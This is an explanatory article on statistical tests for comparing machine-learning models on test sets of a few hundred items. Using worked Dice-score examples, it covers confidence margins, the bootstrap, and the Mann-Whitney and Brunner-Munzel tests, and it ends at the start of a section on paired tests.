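# Statistical tests for comparing models on test sets of a few hundred items

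## What a difference between two test scores can mean

A test set is a collection of examples held back from training and used to measure how well a machine-learning model works. Each example is called an *item*, and might be an image, an exam question, an online comment or a software bug to repair. Suppose two models are tested on the same 200 items, and one gets 78% right while the other gets 75%. The three-point gap may reflect a lasting difference between the models, or it may come from luck in which items were chosen, in which case another 200 might have reversed the order. Statisticians use tests to distinguish these explanations, or at least to estimate how well the data can distinguish them. One of the best known is the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two groups of numbers by their rank order.

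Small test sets and randomness in training both make it hard to compare models. A neural network usually starts with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and works through the training data in a random order. A number called the *seed* fixes the starting weights and the order. One complete training with one seed is a *run*, and two runs of the same recipe with different seeds give models with somewhat different scores. This variation matters a good deal when researchers compare *pretraining*, in which a model starts from weights learned on other, usually larger, datasets, with *training from scratch*, in which it starts from random weights.

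### How a test set produces a score

Nearly every reported score rests on the assumption that the test items are independent random draws from a larger population, such as all the scans that a group of hospitals might take. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. People want to know the model's average performance over that population, but nobody can observe it, so they use the test set score as an estimate.

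Some test scores are the mean of *per-item scores*, one for each item in the test set. For accuracy, the per-item score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For segmentation, where the model outlines an organ or a tumour in an image, a common per-item score is the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 (no overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline) to 1 (perfect overlap).

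Other scores, such as F1 and AUROC, are defined only for a whole test set, not for single items. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's alarms that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the model finds). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher output from the model than a randomly chosen negative one. Such scores can depend heavily on a few items. If 20 of 200 comments are abusive, and a model catches 14 of them and raises 6 false alarms, its F1 is 0.70. Catching one more would raise F1 to 0.73 but accuracy by only half a point, so F1 behaves here as if the test set were much smaller.

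**A score of 75% on 200 items has a margin of about plus or minus 6 points**, giving a 95% interval from 69% to 81%. This margin comes from a textbook formula that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) derives from the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent draws roughly follow a bell curve. For accuracy p on N items, the standard error, a typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy, is √(p(1 − p)/N). Here it is √(0.75 × 0.25/200), or about 0.031, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Bowyer and colleagues distrust this formula on small test sets and prefer alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is nearly the same here, 68.6% to 80.5%.

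The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so cutting it from 6 points to 3 takes 800 items, and cutting it to 1 point takes 7,200. Adding items reduces only the uncertainty of the average. André and colleagues point out that if a model outlines some tumours well and others badly, the spread of its Dice scores from image to image stays the same however many images the researchers add. More images only make the estimate of that spread more precise.

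### Why so many test sets hold a few hundred items or fewer

The obvious solution is to add items, but good items are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues describe CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of around $2 million. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) consists of original problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours to solve.

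Medical data depend on patients as well as experts. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, went through 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading medical-imaging conference. Among the papers with a separate test set, the median size was 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation, and a quarter of the segmentation papers had 25 images or fewer. The median gain over the next-best method was 0.01, one point of accuracy or of Dice. On 500 images, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of nearly four points. (The two kinds of task are not quite comparable. A classified image yields one bit, right or wrong, while a Dice score sums up a judgement on every pixel, so 62 segmented images hold more information than 62 classified ones.)

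Testing *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and calling tools, adds running costs to the cost of writing the tasks. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars for a frontier model, and a development team may need dozens of passes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that running each configuration once on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a standardised comparison, cost roughly $40,000. The newer Terminal-Bench 3.0, whose tasks cover coding and other computer work, began with 74 tasks that domain experts had reviewed.

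| Test set | One item | Number of items | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD | a labelled contract | 510 | Bowyer and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | a software-repair task | 500 | Bowyer and colleagues |
| MICCAI 2023 classification papers (median) | a medical image | 500 | Christodoulou and colleagues |
| USACO | a programming-contest problem | 307 | Ndzomga |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | a mathematics problem | 295 | Epoch AI |
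| GAIA | a task for a general assistant | 165 | Ndzomga |
| MLE-bench | a data-science competition | 75 | Bowyer and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | a computer task | 74 | Terminal-Bench |
| MICCAI 2023 segmentation papers (median) | a medical image | 62 | Christodoulou and colleagues |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | a harder mathematics problem | 43 | Epoch AI |

### Better model, better method, or better in general

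"A beats B" can be a claim about two finished models, about two ways of making models, or about performance over a whole range of tasks. The distinction goes back to *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998), which sorted the statistical questions of machine learning into nine. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) reduces the comparisons to the three above. Each has its own *random factor*, meaning whatever was drawn by chance from a large set of possibilities to which the conclusion should generalise. Using a test that allows for the wrong factor can lead to a confident conclusion about the wrong question.

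**Is this trained model better than that one?** Dietterich imagines a company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells. The company trains a classifier once and builds it into every instrument, so it needs the most accurate classifier, whatever method produced it. The chance in this comparison comes from the choice of test items, and the sample size is the number of independent items.

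The number of independent observations in a test set can be far smaller than the number of rows in the file. In one of Williams's worked examples, the classifiers decide, for each second of a video, whether a given mouse is visible. The test set holds 20,343 examples, but they come from only 176 combinations of a mouse and a two-minute clip, and neighbouring seconds are strongly alike. Williams averages within each combination and works with 176 observations. What counts as one independent observation is called the *unit of analysis*. In medical imaging it is often the patient, since images of the same patient resemble each other.

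Treating the test questions as a random sample is a choice. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the test questions themselves, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from sampling the questions. Two language models can therefore differ significantly on the test questions even when the data don't show which is better on similar questions in general. Most leaderboard readers probably care about generalized accuracy.

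**Is this training method better than that one?** Dietterich's example is an e-mail program that learns to filter junk mail from each user's own messages. The company can't ship a finished classifier, so it has to choose a learning algorithm that will do well on training sets that don't exist yet. The scores now vary by chance with the training data and the seed as well as the test items. Dietterich notes that adding or deleting a few training examples can change the resulting classifier a great deal, and that a network depends critically on its random starting weights. He also lists wrong labels as a source of random variation, and they limit the accuracy any algorithm can reach. Carefully made sets contain such errors too. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

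A hospital that will install one particular network needs to compare trained models. A researcher who claims that pretraining helps needs to compare methods, and one run with pretraining and one without can't show how much of the gap a different random seed would remove. Williams suggests simplifying the comparison of methods by treating the test set as so large that its own variation drops out. That isn't safe with a few hundred items, so the analysis has to combine the variation from items and from runs.

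If the question is whether one model is better than another across many tasks, the random factor is the task or data set. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, stresses that the sample size is then the number of data sets, however many items each one holds. This number can be as small as five and is usually well below 30. Adding ten thousand images to one data set improves the estimate for that data set but doesn't increase the sample size.

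### What a test reports

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of over 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. Readers often misread the statistics that do appear. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found persistent errors even among people with advanced statistical training. This section explains the terms with one example, in which model A gets 150 of 200 items right (75%) and model B gets 158 of a different 200 right (79%). Separate sets keep the arithmetic simple, but when both models take the same items, an item-by-item comparison is generally more sensitive.

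The *null hypothesis* is the statement that a test tries to reject, here that A and B have the same accuracy in the population. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the calculation were true. The four-point difference has a standard error of about 4.2 points, which gives p ≈ 0.34. If the models were equally accurate, about a third of such experiments would show a difference of at least four points in either direction.

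A p-value of 0.34 does not mean the models have a 34% chance of being equal. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this first among 25 misinterpretations in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The calculation assumes the models are equal, so it cannot also give the probability that they are. A large p-value is not evidence that A and B are equally good either, since the true difference most compatible with these data is four points in B's favour. A small p-value suggests that at least one of the test's assumptions fits badly, but that may not be the null hypothesis. For example, someone may have run twenty comparisons and reported only the best one.

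Researchers usually fix a cut-off in advance, most often 0.05, and call a result *statistically significant* when p is at or below it. A *false positive* is a significant result where no difference exists. When the test's assumptions hold, the cut-off sets the false positive rate for each test separately, so the chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. With ten independent comparisons, no real differences and a cut-off of 0.05, that chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%. The Bonferroni correction, which Williams describes, divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons.

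*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. If B's true advantage were four points, an experiment like this one would reach p < 0.05 only about one time in six. A study this small would therefore probably give a non-significant result whether B was four points better or no better.

A *confidence interval* gives a range of differences instead of a yes-or-no result. For the difference between A and B, the 95% interval runs from B being about 4 points worse to B being about 12 points better. The 95% describes the procedure. If the assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals computed this way over many repeated samples would contain the true difference. Greenland and colleagues explain that the interval contains every difference that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. Here it includes zero, but it also includes a ten-point advantage for B, which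 would be a large improvement.

### The bootstrap, and what "nonparametric" leaves out

The formula behind the margin of 6 points works for averages but not for F1 or AUROC. For those, the usual tool is the *bootstrap*, which imitates drawing new test sets by reusing the one at hand. From a test set of 200 items, a computer draws 200 items at random *with replacement*, so that some items appear twice or more and others drop out. It computes the score on this new set, then repeats this many times. Bowyer and colleagues use 10,000 repetitions. A 95% interval runs between the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. To compare two models on the same items, the computer draws each item together with both models' results and records the difference between their scores on each new set.

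Redrawing items only simulates a new test set. The trained weights stay the same, so a bootstrap over the items of one run doesn't measure how the score would vary with another training seed. It also can't account for kinds of items missing from the original sample. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals on fewer than 100 items, where they tend to be too narrow.

The bootstrap and the Mann-Whitney U test are *nonparametric*, meaning that they do not assume a particular shape, such as a bell curve, for the distribution of the scores. Such assumptions are often unsuitable for evaluation data. When two models answer the same item right or wrong, the difference between their scores can only be −1, 0 or 1, and Williams considers a bell curve not credible for such numbers. Dice scores, which lie between 0 and 1, frequently cluster near the top, with a tail of failures.

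Nonparametric methods still assume random sampling or randomization, though, as Greenland and colleagues point out. They also assume that observations are independent, so running a rank test on all 20,343 seconds of the mouse video means treating each second as a separate piece of evidence.

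## The Mann-Whitney U test on two sets of per-item scores

The 75% and 79% above are averages. The Mann-Whitney U test uses the order of the scores instead. It compares every per-item score of one model with every per-item score of the other and counts how often each model scores higher. If the two models score alike, each should win about half of these comparisons.

Frank Wilcoxon proposed an equivalent of the Mann-Whitney U test in 1945 but gave only a few values of its distribution. Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*, worked out the full distribution for small samples and proved that it approaches a normal distribution for large ones. Many statistics packages call the test the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is easy to confuse with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired scores.

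### Counting wins

In an invented example, a team trains one segmentation network from scratch and another from pretrained weights, then computes a Dice score for each network on each of the same eight images. The Mann-Whitney test does not use this pairing, so for now the sixteen scores can be treated as if they came from sixteen different images.

The first step is to pool the scores and rank them from 1 (lowest) to 16 (highest).

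| Network | Dice scores | Ranks in the pool | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | .42 .51 .58 .66 .73 .79 .85 .90 | 1 3 5 7 9 12 13 14 | 64 |
| Pretrained | .46 .56 .61 .72 .75 .78 .92 .98 | 2 4 6 8 10 11 15 16 | 72 |

The second step turns a rank sum into U. For a group of n₁ scores with rank sum R₁, the formula is U₁ = R₁ − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2. The subtracted term is the smallest rank sum the group could have, which is 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 for a group of eight. The pretrained network's U is therefore 72 − 36 = 36, and the other network's is 64 − 36 = 28.

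A network's U is the number of pairs, each made up of one pretrained score and one scratch score, in which that network's score is higher. The pretrained score of .78 has rank 11 in the pool and rank 6 among the pretrained scores, so it is higher than 11 − 6 = 5 of the scratch scores. Adding these counts for all the pretrained scores, from lowest to highest, gives U = 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 8 + 8 = 36 out of 8 × 8 = 64 pairs. The scratch network's U is the remaining 28.

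Some authors use a formula that counts the other group's wins. Chicco, Sichenze and Jurman (2025), in *A simple guide to the use of Student's t-test, Mann-Whitney U test*, and two other tests, define U as n₁n₂ + n₁(n₁ + 1)/2 − R₁, which is 28 for the pretrained group. Either number is correct, but if a paper reports "U = 28" without saying which group's wins it counted, readers can't tell which network did better.

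U ranges from 0 to n₁n₂, and n₁n₂/2 corresponds to no difference between the groups. U = 0 means that every score in one group is lower than every score in the other, which is the largest difference the test can measure. One table in the guide by Chicco and colleagues wrongly labels U = 0 as no difference.

### From U to a p-value

If both sets of scores came from the same distribution, the labels "scratch" and "pretrained" would be arbitrary, so each of the 12,870 ways of giving eight of the sixteen ranks to the pretrained network would be equally likely. The exact p-value is the fraction of these that give a U at least as far from 32 as the observed 36. U is 36 or more in 4,639 of them and, by symmetry, 28 or less in another 4,639, so p = 9,278/12,870 ≈ 0.72.

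Mann and Whitney used a recurrence to count the arrangements that give each value of U, which avoids listing all 12,870. It works by removing the largest score in the pool, which leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. If that score belongs to the first group, it is higher than all n₂ scores in the second and adds n₂ to the first group's wins. If it belongs to the second group, it adds nothing to them. The number of arrangements with a given U is therefore the number with U − n₂ for groups of n₁ − 1 and n₂, plus the number with U for groups of n₁ and n₂ − 1. Their tables stopped at eight scores per group, where they judged the distribution almost normal.

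For larger groups, software usually uses that normal approximation. Under the null hypothesis, U has mean n₁n₂/2. Its variance is n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/12, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *U test* entry. In the example, the mean is 32 and the variance is 64 × 17/12 ≈ 90.7, so the standard deviation is 9.5. The observed U is 4 above the mean, or 0.42 standard deviations, which gives p ≈ 0.67. A common adjustment, the *continuity correction*, moves U 0.5 towards the mean because U takes only whole or half values. This gives p ≈ 0.71, close to the exact 0.72.

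With eight scores in each group, a two-sided p-value falls below 0.05 only when one network scores higher in at least 51 of the 64 pairs, about 80%. Very small groups can't reach 0.05 at all. With three scores in each group there are only 20 arrangements, so even if one network wins every pair, p = 2/20 = 0.10. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* puts the limit at a total of seven observations, and the smallest possible p-value for groups of four and three is indeed 2/35 ≈ 0.057. This matters when each observation is a whole training run, because three runs with pretraining and three without can never differ significantly at the 0.05 level, however far apart their scores are.

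### The probability of superiority

The range of U depends on the group sizes, so U is hard to interpret by itself. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives the share of pairs won, here 36/64 = 0.5625. This estimates the *probability of superiority*, the chance that a random score from one group exceeds a random score from the other, with ties counted as half.

Software engineers often call this quantity A12, after Vargha and Delaney. It is also an AUROC, with "pretrained" as the positive class and the Dice score as the classifier's output, so 0.5625 measures how well one could guess from a Dice score which network produced it. Grendár (2025) bases his account of the test on this identity in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*.

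Other measures rescale the same count. *Cliff's delta* is the share of contests won minus the share lost, which equals twice the probability of superiority minus one. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference. The *odds* are wins divided by losses.

| Quantity | Formula | Pretrained against scratch |
|---|---|---|
| U | contests won, ties as half | 36 |
| Probability of superiority, A12, AUROC | U/(n₁n₂) | 0.56 |
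| Cliff's delta | 2U/(n₁n₂) − 1 | 0.125 |
| Odds | U/(n₁n₂ − U) | 1.29 |

Unlike the p-value, the probability of superiority doesn't drift towards an extreme as the samples grow. *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test* (Karch, 2021) shows this with a European survey in which 14,430 women and 12,199 men said how often they had felt depressed. Counting "more often" as superior, the probability of superiority was 55.4% for women and 44.6% for men. The two groups overlap almost entirely, but the p-value was below 0.001, as one should expect with more than 26,000 answers. In the eight-image example, the estimated probability of superiority is slightly larger, 0.56 against 0.55, but p is 0.72.

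### Ties in 0/1 and rubric scores

Per-item accuracy scores are tied very often because each can only be 0 or 1, while Dice scores rarely are. Tied scores each get the average of the ranks they would have occupied, and each tie between the two sets adds half a win to both.

In the earlier example, model A is right on 150 of 200 items and model B is right on 158 of a different 200, which gives 40,000 pairs. B wins a pair when its item is right and A's is wrong, which happens in 158 × 50 = 7,900 pairs. The scores tie in 25,800 pairs. Each tie counts as half a win, so B's U is 7,900 + 12,900 = 20,800, and its probability of superiority is 20,800 / 40,000 = 0.52. For 0/1 scores this probability is always 0.5 plus half the difference in accuracy, so it adds no information beyond the four-point gap.

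Ties also make U less variable, and the variance formula needs a correction. With N scores in the pool and t the size of each group of tied scores, the variance becomes

n₁n₂/12 × [(N + 1) − Σ(t³ − t)/(N(N − 1))].

The pool in this example has two tied groups, 308 right answers and 92 wrong ones. The uncorrected standard deviation of U is 1,156, which gives p ≈ 0.49. The corrected one is 843, which gives p ≈ 0.34, matching the direct comparison of the two percentages. They match because, as StatsDirect's *Mann-Whitney U Test* page explains, the test with ties is equivalent to a chi-square test for trend, and with only two possible scores that is the ordinary comparison of two proportions. So there is little reason to run a rank test on 0/1 scores, and any software used for one must correct for ties.

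The Mann-Whitney U test is better suited to rubric scores, such as a grader's marks from 1 to 4. The marks have an order, but the distances between them are arbitrary, and a test on averages depends on those distances. Karch constructs a trial with 10,000 patients in each group and four grades of improvement. The four grades contain 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the control group, and 15%, 35%, 35% and 15% of the treatment group. With the grades coded 1 to 4, a t-test (the standard test for a difference between two means) gives p > 0.999. With the lowest grade coded 0, it gives p = 0.005 in favour of the treatment. The Mann-Whitney result is the same under both codings because the order of the grades doesn't change.

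### Neither a test of means nor a test of medians

The Mann-Whitney test is a comparison of medians, as textbooks often present it, only when the two distributions have the same shape and one is shifted along the scale. In that case the means, the medians and the probability of superiority all move in the same direction, and the test detects the shift. Dice scores can hardly meet this condition, because a distribution already crowded near 1 has no room to shift upwards without changing shape.

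When the two score distributions have different shapes, the mean can favor one model while U favors the other. Suppose two networks each segment a different set of ten images.

| Network | Dice scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | .70 .71 .72 .73 .74 .75 .76 .77 .78 .79 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| D | .05 .10 .80 .81 .82 .83 .84 .85 .86 .87 | 0.683 | 0.825 |

Eight of D's scores are higher than all of C's, and the other two are lower than all of them. D therefore wins 80 of the 100 pairwise comparisons, and the Mann-Whitney test gives p ≈ 0.02 in its favour. D's mean is six points lower, however, because it missed two tumours almost completely. The test uses only ranks, so these two failures count the same whether they score 0.05 or 0.69. D may well be the better tool if a doctor checks every outline, since an outline with a Dice score of 0.05 is easy to spot, but C is probably safer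 if nobody checks.

The test can also give a tiny p-value when the medians are equal. Karch simulated one group with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another with half its scores between 0 and 0.5 and half between 0.5 and 1.5. Both medians are 0.5, but the probability of superiority is 0.5625 in favour of the second group, the same as in the eight-image example. With a thousand scores per group, the test rejects almost every time, so a researcher who reported the result as a difference in medians would almost always be wrong.

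The reverse happens with coarse scores. In another of Karch's examples, 40% of control patients show no improvement and 60% a slight one, while 60% of treated patients show a slight improvement and 40% are free of symptoms. Both medians are "slight improvement", but a random treated patient does better than a random control patient 64% of the time and never does worse.

Pairwise Mann-Whitney tests are also a poor basis for a leaderboard, because the probability of superiority can't always put more than two models in order. Suppose model A has rubric scores of 2, 4 and 9, model B has 1, 6 and 8, and model C has 3, 5 and 7. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of nine pairs, and all three models have a mean of 5. Slides from the Australian biostatistics group ViCBiostat show the same problem with dice, each of which beats the next at least two times in three, and conclude that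 no ordering of distributions is consistent with the test.

### Which null hypothesis a small p-value rejects

Mann and Whitney's null hypothesis was that the two distributions are identical. They showed that if scores from one distribution tend to be lower than scores from the other along the whole scale, the test's chance of rejecting the null hypothesis approaches certainty as the samples grow. Many real pairs of distributions, including C and D, are neither identical nor ordered in this way, and it is less obvious what the test shows about them.

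Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?*, explain that the same Mann-Whitney calculation and p-value can go with many sets of hypotheses and assumptions, which they call *perspectives*. Each perspective gives the p-value a different meaning. Karch discusses three perspectives, all of which assume independent observations.

| Null hypothesis | Further assumption | What happens without it |
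|---|---|---|
| The distributions are identical | none | not applicable, but rejection doesn't show which group tends to score higher, and the test can miss differences in spread |
| The medians are equal | equal medians imply identical distributions | false positives can approach 100% |
| The probability of superiority is 0.5 | a probability of 0.5 implies identical distributions | false positives reached about 9% in a simulation at the 5% level |

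Most people comparing models have the last of these null hypotheses in mind, because they want to know whether one model tends to score higher. The simulation behind the 9% figure used two bell curves with the same centre, one twice as wide as the other, and one group twice as large as the other. Neither population tends to score higher, but the test rejected the null hypothesis in about 9% of trials, and the rate was no lower with samples of 1,000 or more.

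The test's false positive rate depends on whether the smaller or larger group has the wider spread. *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter*, a paper on trials that analyse their data in stages, found that the test rejects too often in some arrangements and too rarely in others. For Karch's two bell curves, a large-sample calculation gives about 9% false positives when the smaller group has the wider spread, 3% when the larger group does, and 6% when the groups are the same size. Two models are usually tested on the same number of items, so the error is often mild when comparing them. It is more serious when the groups are naturally unequal in size, such as a few successful runs against many failed ones.

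Statisticians still disagree about how to describe the null hypothesis. Grendár argues that "identical distributions" is too broad because the test concerns whether the AUROC is 0.5, and he derives a distribution for U that suits this narrower hypothesis. *How do my distributions differ?*, a 2026 paper, also gives the null as a probability of 0.5. It adds that the test needs no assumptions about the distributions, but Karch's simulation contradicts this claim for the standard version of the test. The narrower null hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs a different standard error.

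*Who gives Direction to Statistical Testing?* (Schlag, 2015) surveyed 32 economics papers that used the Mann-Whitney test or its paired counterpart, and reports that all of them wrongly claimed evidence that one method was better. Without further assumptions, the tests showed only that the methods differed.

### The Brunner-Munzel test

The Brunner-Munzel test also uses the probability of superiority, but does not require the two distributions to be identical under the null hypothesis. The Mann-Whitney formula for the standard error of U assumes they are identical, so with eight scores per group and no ties it always gives 9.5. The Brunner-Munzel test instead estimates the standard error from the scores.

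In the eight-image example, each pretrained score is higher than some share of the scratch scores: 1/8, 2/8, 3/8, 4/8, 5/8, 5/8, 8/8 and 8/8. Each scratch score is likewise higher than some share of the pretrained scores. Dividing the variance of the shares in each group by the group's size and adding the two results gives the square of the standard error of the probability of superiority, which is 0.155 here. The test statistic is (0.5625 − 0.5)/0.155 ≈ 0.40, and a t distribution gives p ≈ 0.69, close to the Mann-Whitney result.

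The same standard error gives a confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.89 for these data. The eight images are therefore compatible with the pretrained network losing about three contests in four or winning almost nine in ten. This interval is much more informative than "p = 0.72", but Fay and Malinovsky (2018) note in *Confidence intervals of the Mann-Whitney parameter* that papers rarely give an effect estimate and an interval with the Mann-Whitney test.

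Karch compared the Mann-Whitney and Brunner-Munzel tests in simulations designed to resemble psychological data. The Brunner-Munzel test's false positive rate never exceeded 6%, and with at least 50 observations in the first group it stayed between 4.9% and 5.2%. The Mann-Whitney test's rate ranged from 3.2% to 10.2% even at the largest sample size, 150 in the first group. Where both tests were valid, their power differed by 1.4 percentage points on average, though the Mann-Whitney test had an advantage of up to 10 points with skewed data and unequal group sizes. Karch recommends Brunner-Munzel as the default.

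Small samples are the main reason for caution. The paper on staged trials found that Brunner-Munzel rejects too often when groups are small, and that the Mann-Whitney test stays closest to its stated error rate if the researcher assumes identical distributions under the null. For groups of fewer than ten, Karch suggests a permutation version of Brunner-Munzel, which reshuffles the group labels. With a few hundred items per model, the ordinary Brunner-Munzel test is probably the better choice for asking which model tends to score higher. With only five runs per model, neither test has much power.

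### Two recent uses

In *Towards Semi-Automatically Comparing Keyword-Based and Semantic Search Accuracy*, Ben Salha, Betka and colleagues (2026) used the test to compare keyword search in Confluence, a company wiki, with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a language model writes an answer from passages retrieved by a search component. Each system handled 63 queries, and the researchers graded every result from 1 (best) to 3. They graded Confluence on how high the right page appeared in the results, and RAG on how complete the answer was.

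The results table gives U = 1,574.5, p = 0.0195 and A12 = 0.397 for RAG. A12 is U divided by 63² (1,574.5/3,969 = 0.397). Lower grades are better, so an A12 below 0.5 favours RAG. For the search component alone, graded by position in its list, U = 1,400.5, p = 0.0015 and A12 = 0.353.

The effect size of 0.1782 in the same table is inconsistent with the p-value of 0.0195 in the same row. The effect size equals the standardised U without a correction for ties, 2.00, divided by the square root of 126, the total number of scores. A standardised U of 2.00 would give p ≈ 0.045. The published p-value fits a calculation that corrects for ties, and the correction is large because there are only three grades. Both calculations lead to the same conclusion at the 0.05 level.

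A12 is computed over all 3,969 pairs of a RAG grade and a Confluence grade, including grades on unrelated queries, and it splits ties evenly. Ben Salha and colleagues read the A12 of 0.397 as showing that RAG did better on about 60% of the queries, but A12 alone can't show on how many of the 63 queries RAG did better. RAG's outright wins must also be fewer than 60% of the pairs, because that figure includes half the ties.

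The two systems also answered the same 63 queries, so the two groups of grades aren't independent. The queries may not be independent either. The researchers collected queries from employees and paraphrased each one three times, which suggests about 21 original questions. If a system that fails on one phrasing tends to fail on the others, the 63 queries provide less evidence than 63 independent ones would. The grading scale also involves judgement. A rank test uses only the order of the grades, but its result depends heavily on whether a page in third place on the list gets the same grade as a partly complete answer.

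In *Evaluating Time Awareness and Cross-modal Active Perception of Large Models*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) put AI models in simulated escape rooms with sound clues and measured how concentrated each model's movements were in a few parts of the room. They used the Mann-Whitney test to compare successful with failed runs, since each run belongs to only one group. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the parts of a run with and without sound, since both measurements come from the same run.

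At the middle difficulty level, successful runs were more concentrated than failed ones while the sound was playing (p = 0.0088). At the hardest level the difference was not significant (p = 0.40), and Dong and colleagues suggest that an additional visual clue diluted the effect of sound. A simpler possible explanation is that only 9 of the 55 runs succeeded at that level, too few to detect anything but a large difference. The 55 runs come from five models in 11 rooms, so runs by the same model probably resemble each other. Treating them as independent is therefore only an approximation, though a better one than in the search study.

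### When the test fits

The Mann-Whitney test fits two groups of scores from different, independent units. The manual for the statistics package Stata, in its entry on Stata's *ranksum* command, specifies two independent samples of unmatched data. In model evaluation that covers fewer cases than its popularity suggests:

- two models tested on separate random samples of items, for instance because the first test set had leaked and the team had to draw another
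- one model tested on two kinds of items, such as scans from two hospitals, with one score per patient
- two training methods compared by whole runs, with one test score for each independently seeded run

The last of these treats the run as the unit of analysis, so five runs on 200 items give five observations per method. Pooling all 1,000 per-item scores would count each item five times, a problem that arises with repeated random seeds.

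The most common comparison, two models scored on the same test set, does not meet these conditions. In the eight-image example, the pretrained network scored higher than the other network on seven of the eight images, usually by a few points. Shuffling its scores among the images would destroy that pattern but would not change U (36) or p (0.72).

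## Tests that compare two models item by item

Small tumours with blurred edges are hard for almost any segmentation network, and large, sharply outlined ones are easy, so the two networks in the eight-image example score similarly on each image even though their scores range from about 0.4 to nearly 1 across images. The Mann-Whitney test treats this variation between images as noise. A *paired test* removes most of it by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item and analysing the differences. Williams points out that machine learning has an advantage over medicine here, because researchers can run two models on the same test set but can usually give a patient only one of two drugs.

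### What pairing saves

Suppose the per-item scores of both models have variance σ², and the correlation between them is ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one model's score on an item gives no hint of the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly. The difference between the two scores on an item has variance

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The variance is 2σ² on separate test sets, where ρ is 0. On a shared test set with ρ = 0.8, the variance is 0.4σ², a fifth as much. The number of items needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance, so 100 shared images measure the average difference as precisely as two separate sets of 500 images each.

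In the eight-image example, ρ is 0.99, which is probably higher than for most real pairs of models. The pretrained network's mean Dice score is 4.25 points higher (0.7225 against 0.68). The standard error of that gap is 1.0 point because both networks were scored on the same eight images. It would be 8.6 points if the sixteen scores came from sixteen different images.

Ignoring the pairing usually makes the Mann-Whitney test too conservative, because its formula for the variance of U assumes that the two sets of scores are independent. If the models do equally well and their scores have a rank correlation of 0.8, the true variance of U in large samples is about a fifth of what the formula gives. A test at the 0.05 level would then produce a false positive about once in 80,000 comparisons instead of once in 20, but it would also miss many real differences. A negative correlation would produce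 too many false positives, though two models trained for the same task rarely fail on opposite items.

Keller, Bengio and Wong, in *Benchmarking Non-Parametric Statistical Tests*, compared paired and unpaired tests on text classifiers. They treated about 800,000 news documents as the whole population, so they knew which classifiers really differed, and drew test sets of 100 to 6,000 documents from it. An unpaired test of two error rates was generally more cautious and less powerful than McNemar's paired test, described below. However, the unpaired test rejected the null hypothesis too often when they compared two similar classifiers on small test sets with few positive documents.

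Pairing is possible only if someone has kept the per-item scores. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, reanalysed the published accuracies of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. Only the totals were public, so the test had to be unpaired. After correcting for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Per-item results might have settled some of them, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

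### Signs and ranks of the differences

Paired tests differ mainly in how much of each difference they use. These are the differences in the example:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | .42 | .51 | .58 | .66 | .73 | .79 | .85 | .90 |
| Pretrained | .46 | .56 | .61 | .72 | .75 | .78 | .92 | .98 |
| Difference | +.04 | +.05 | +.03 | +.06 | +.02 | −.01 | +.07 | +.08 |
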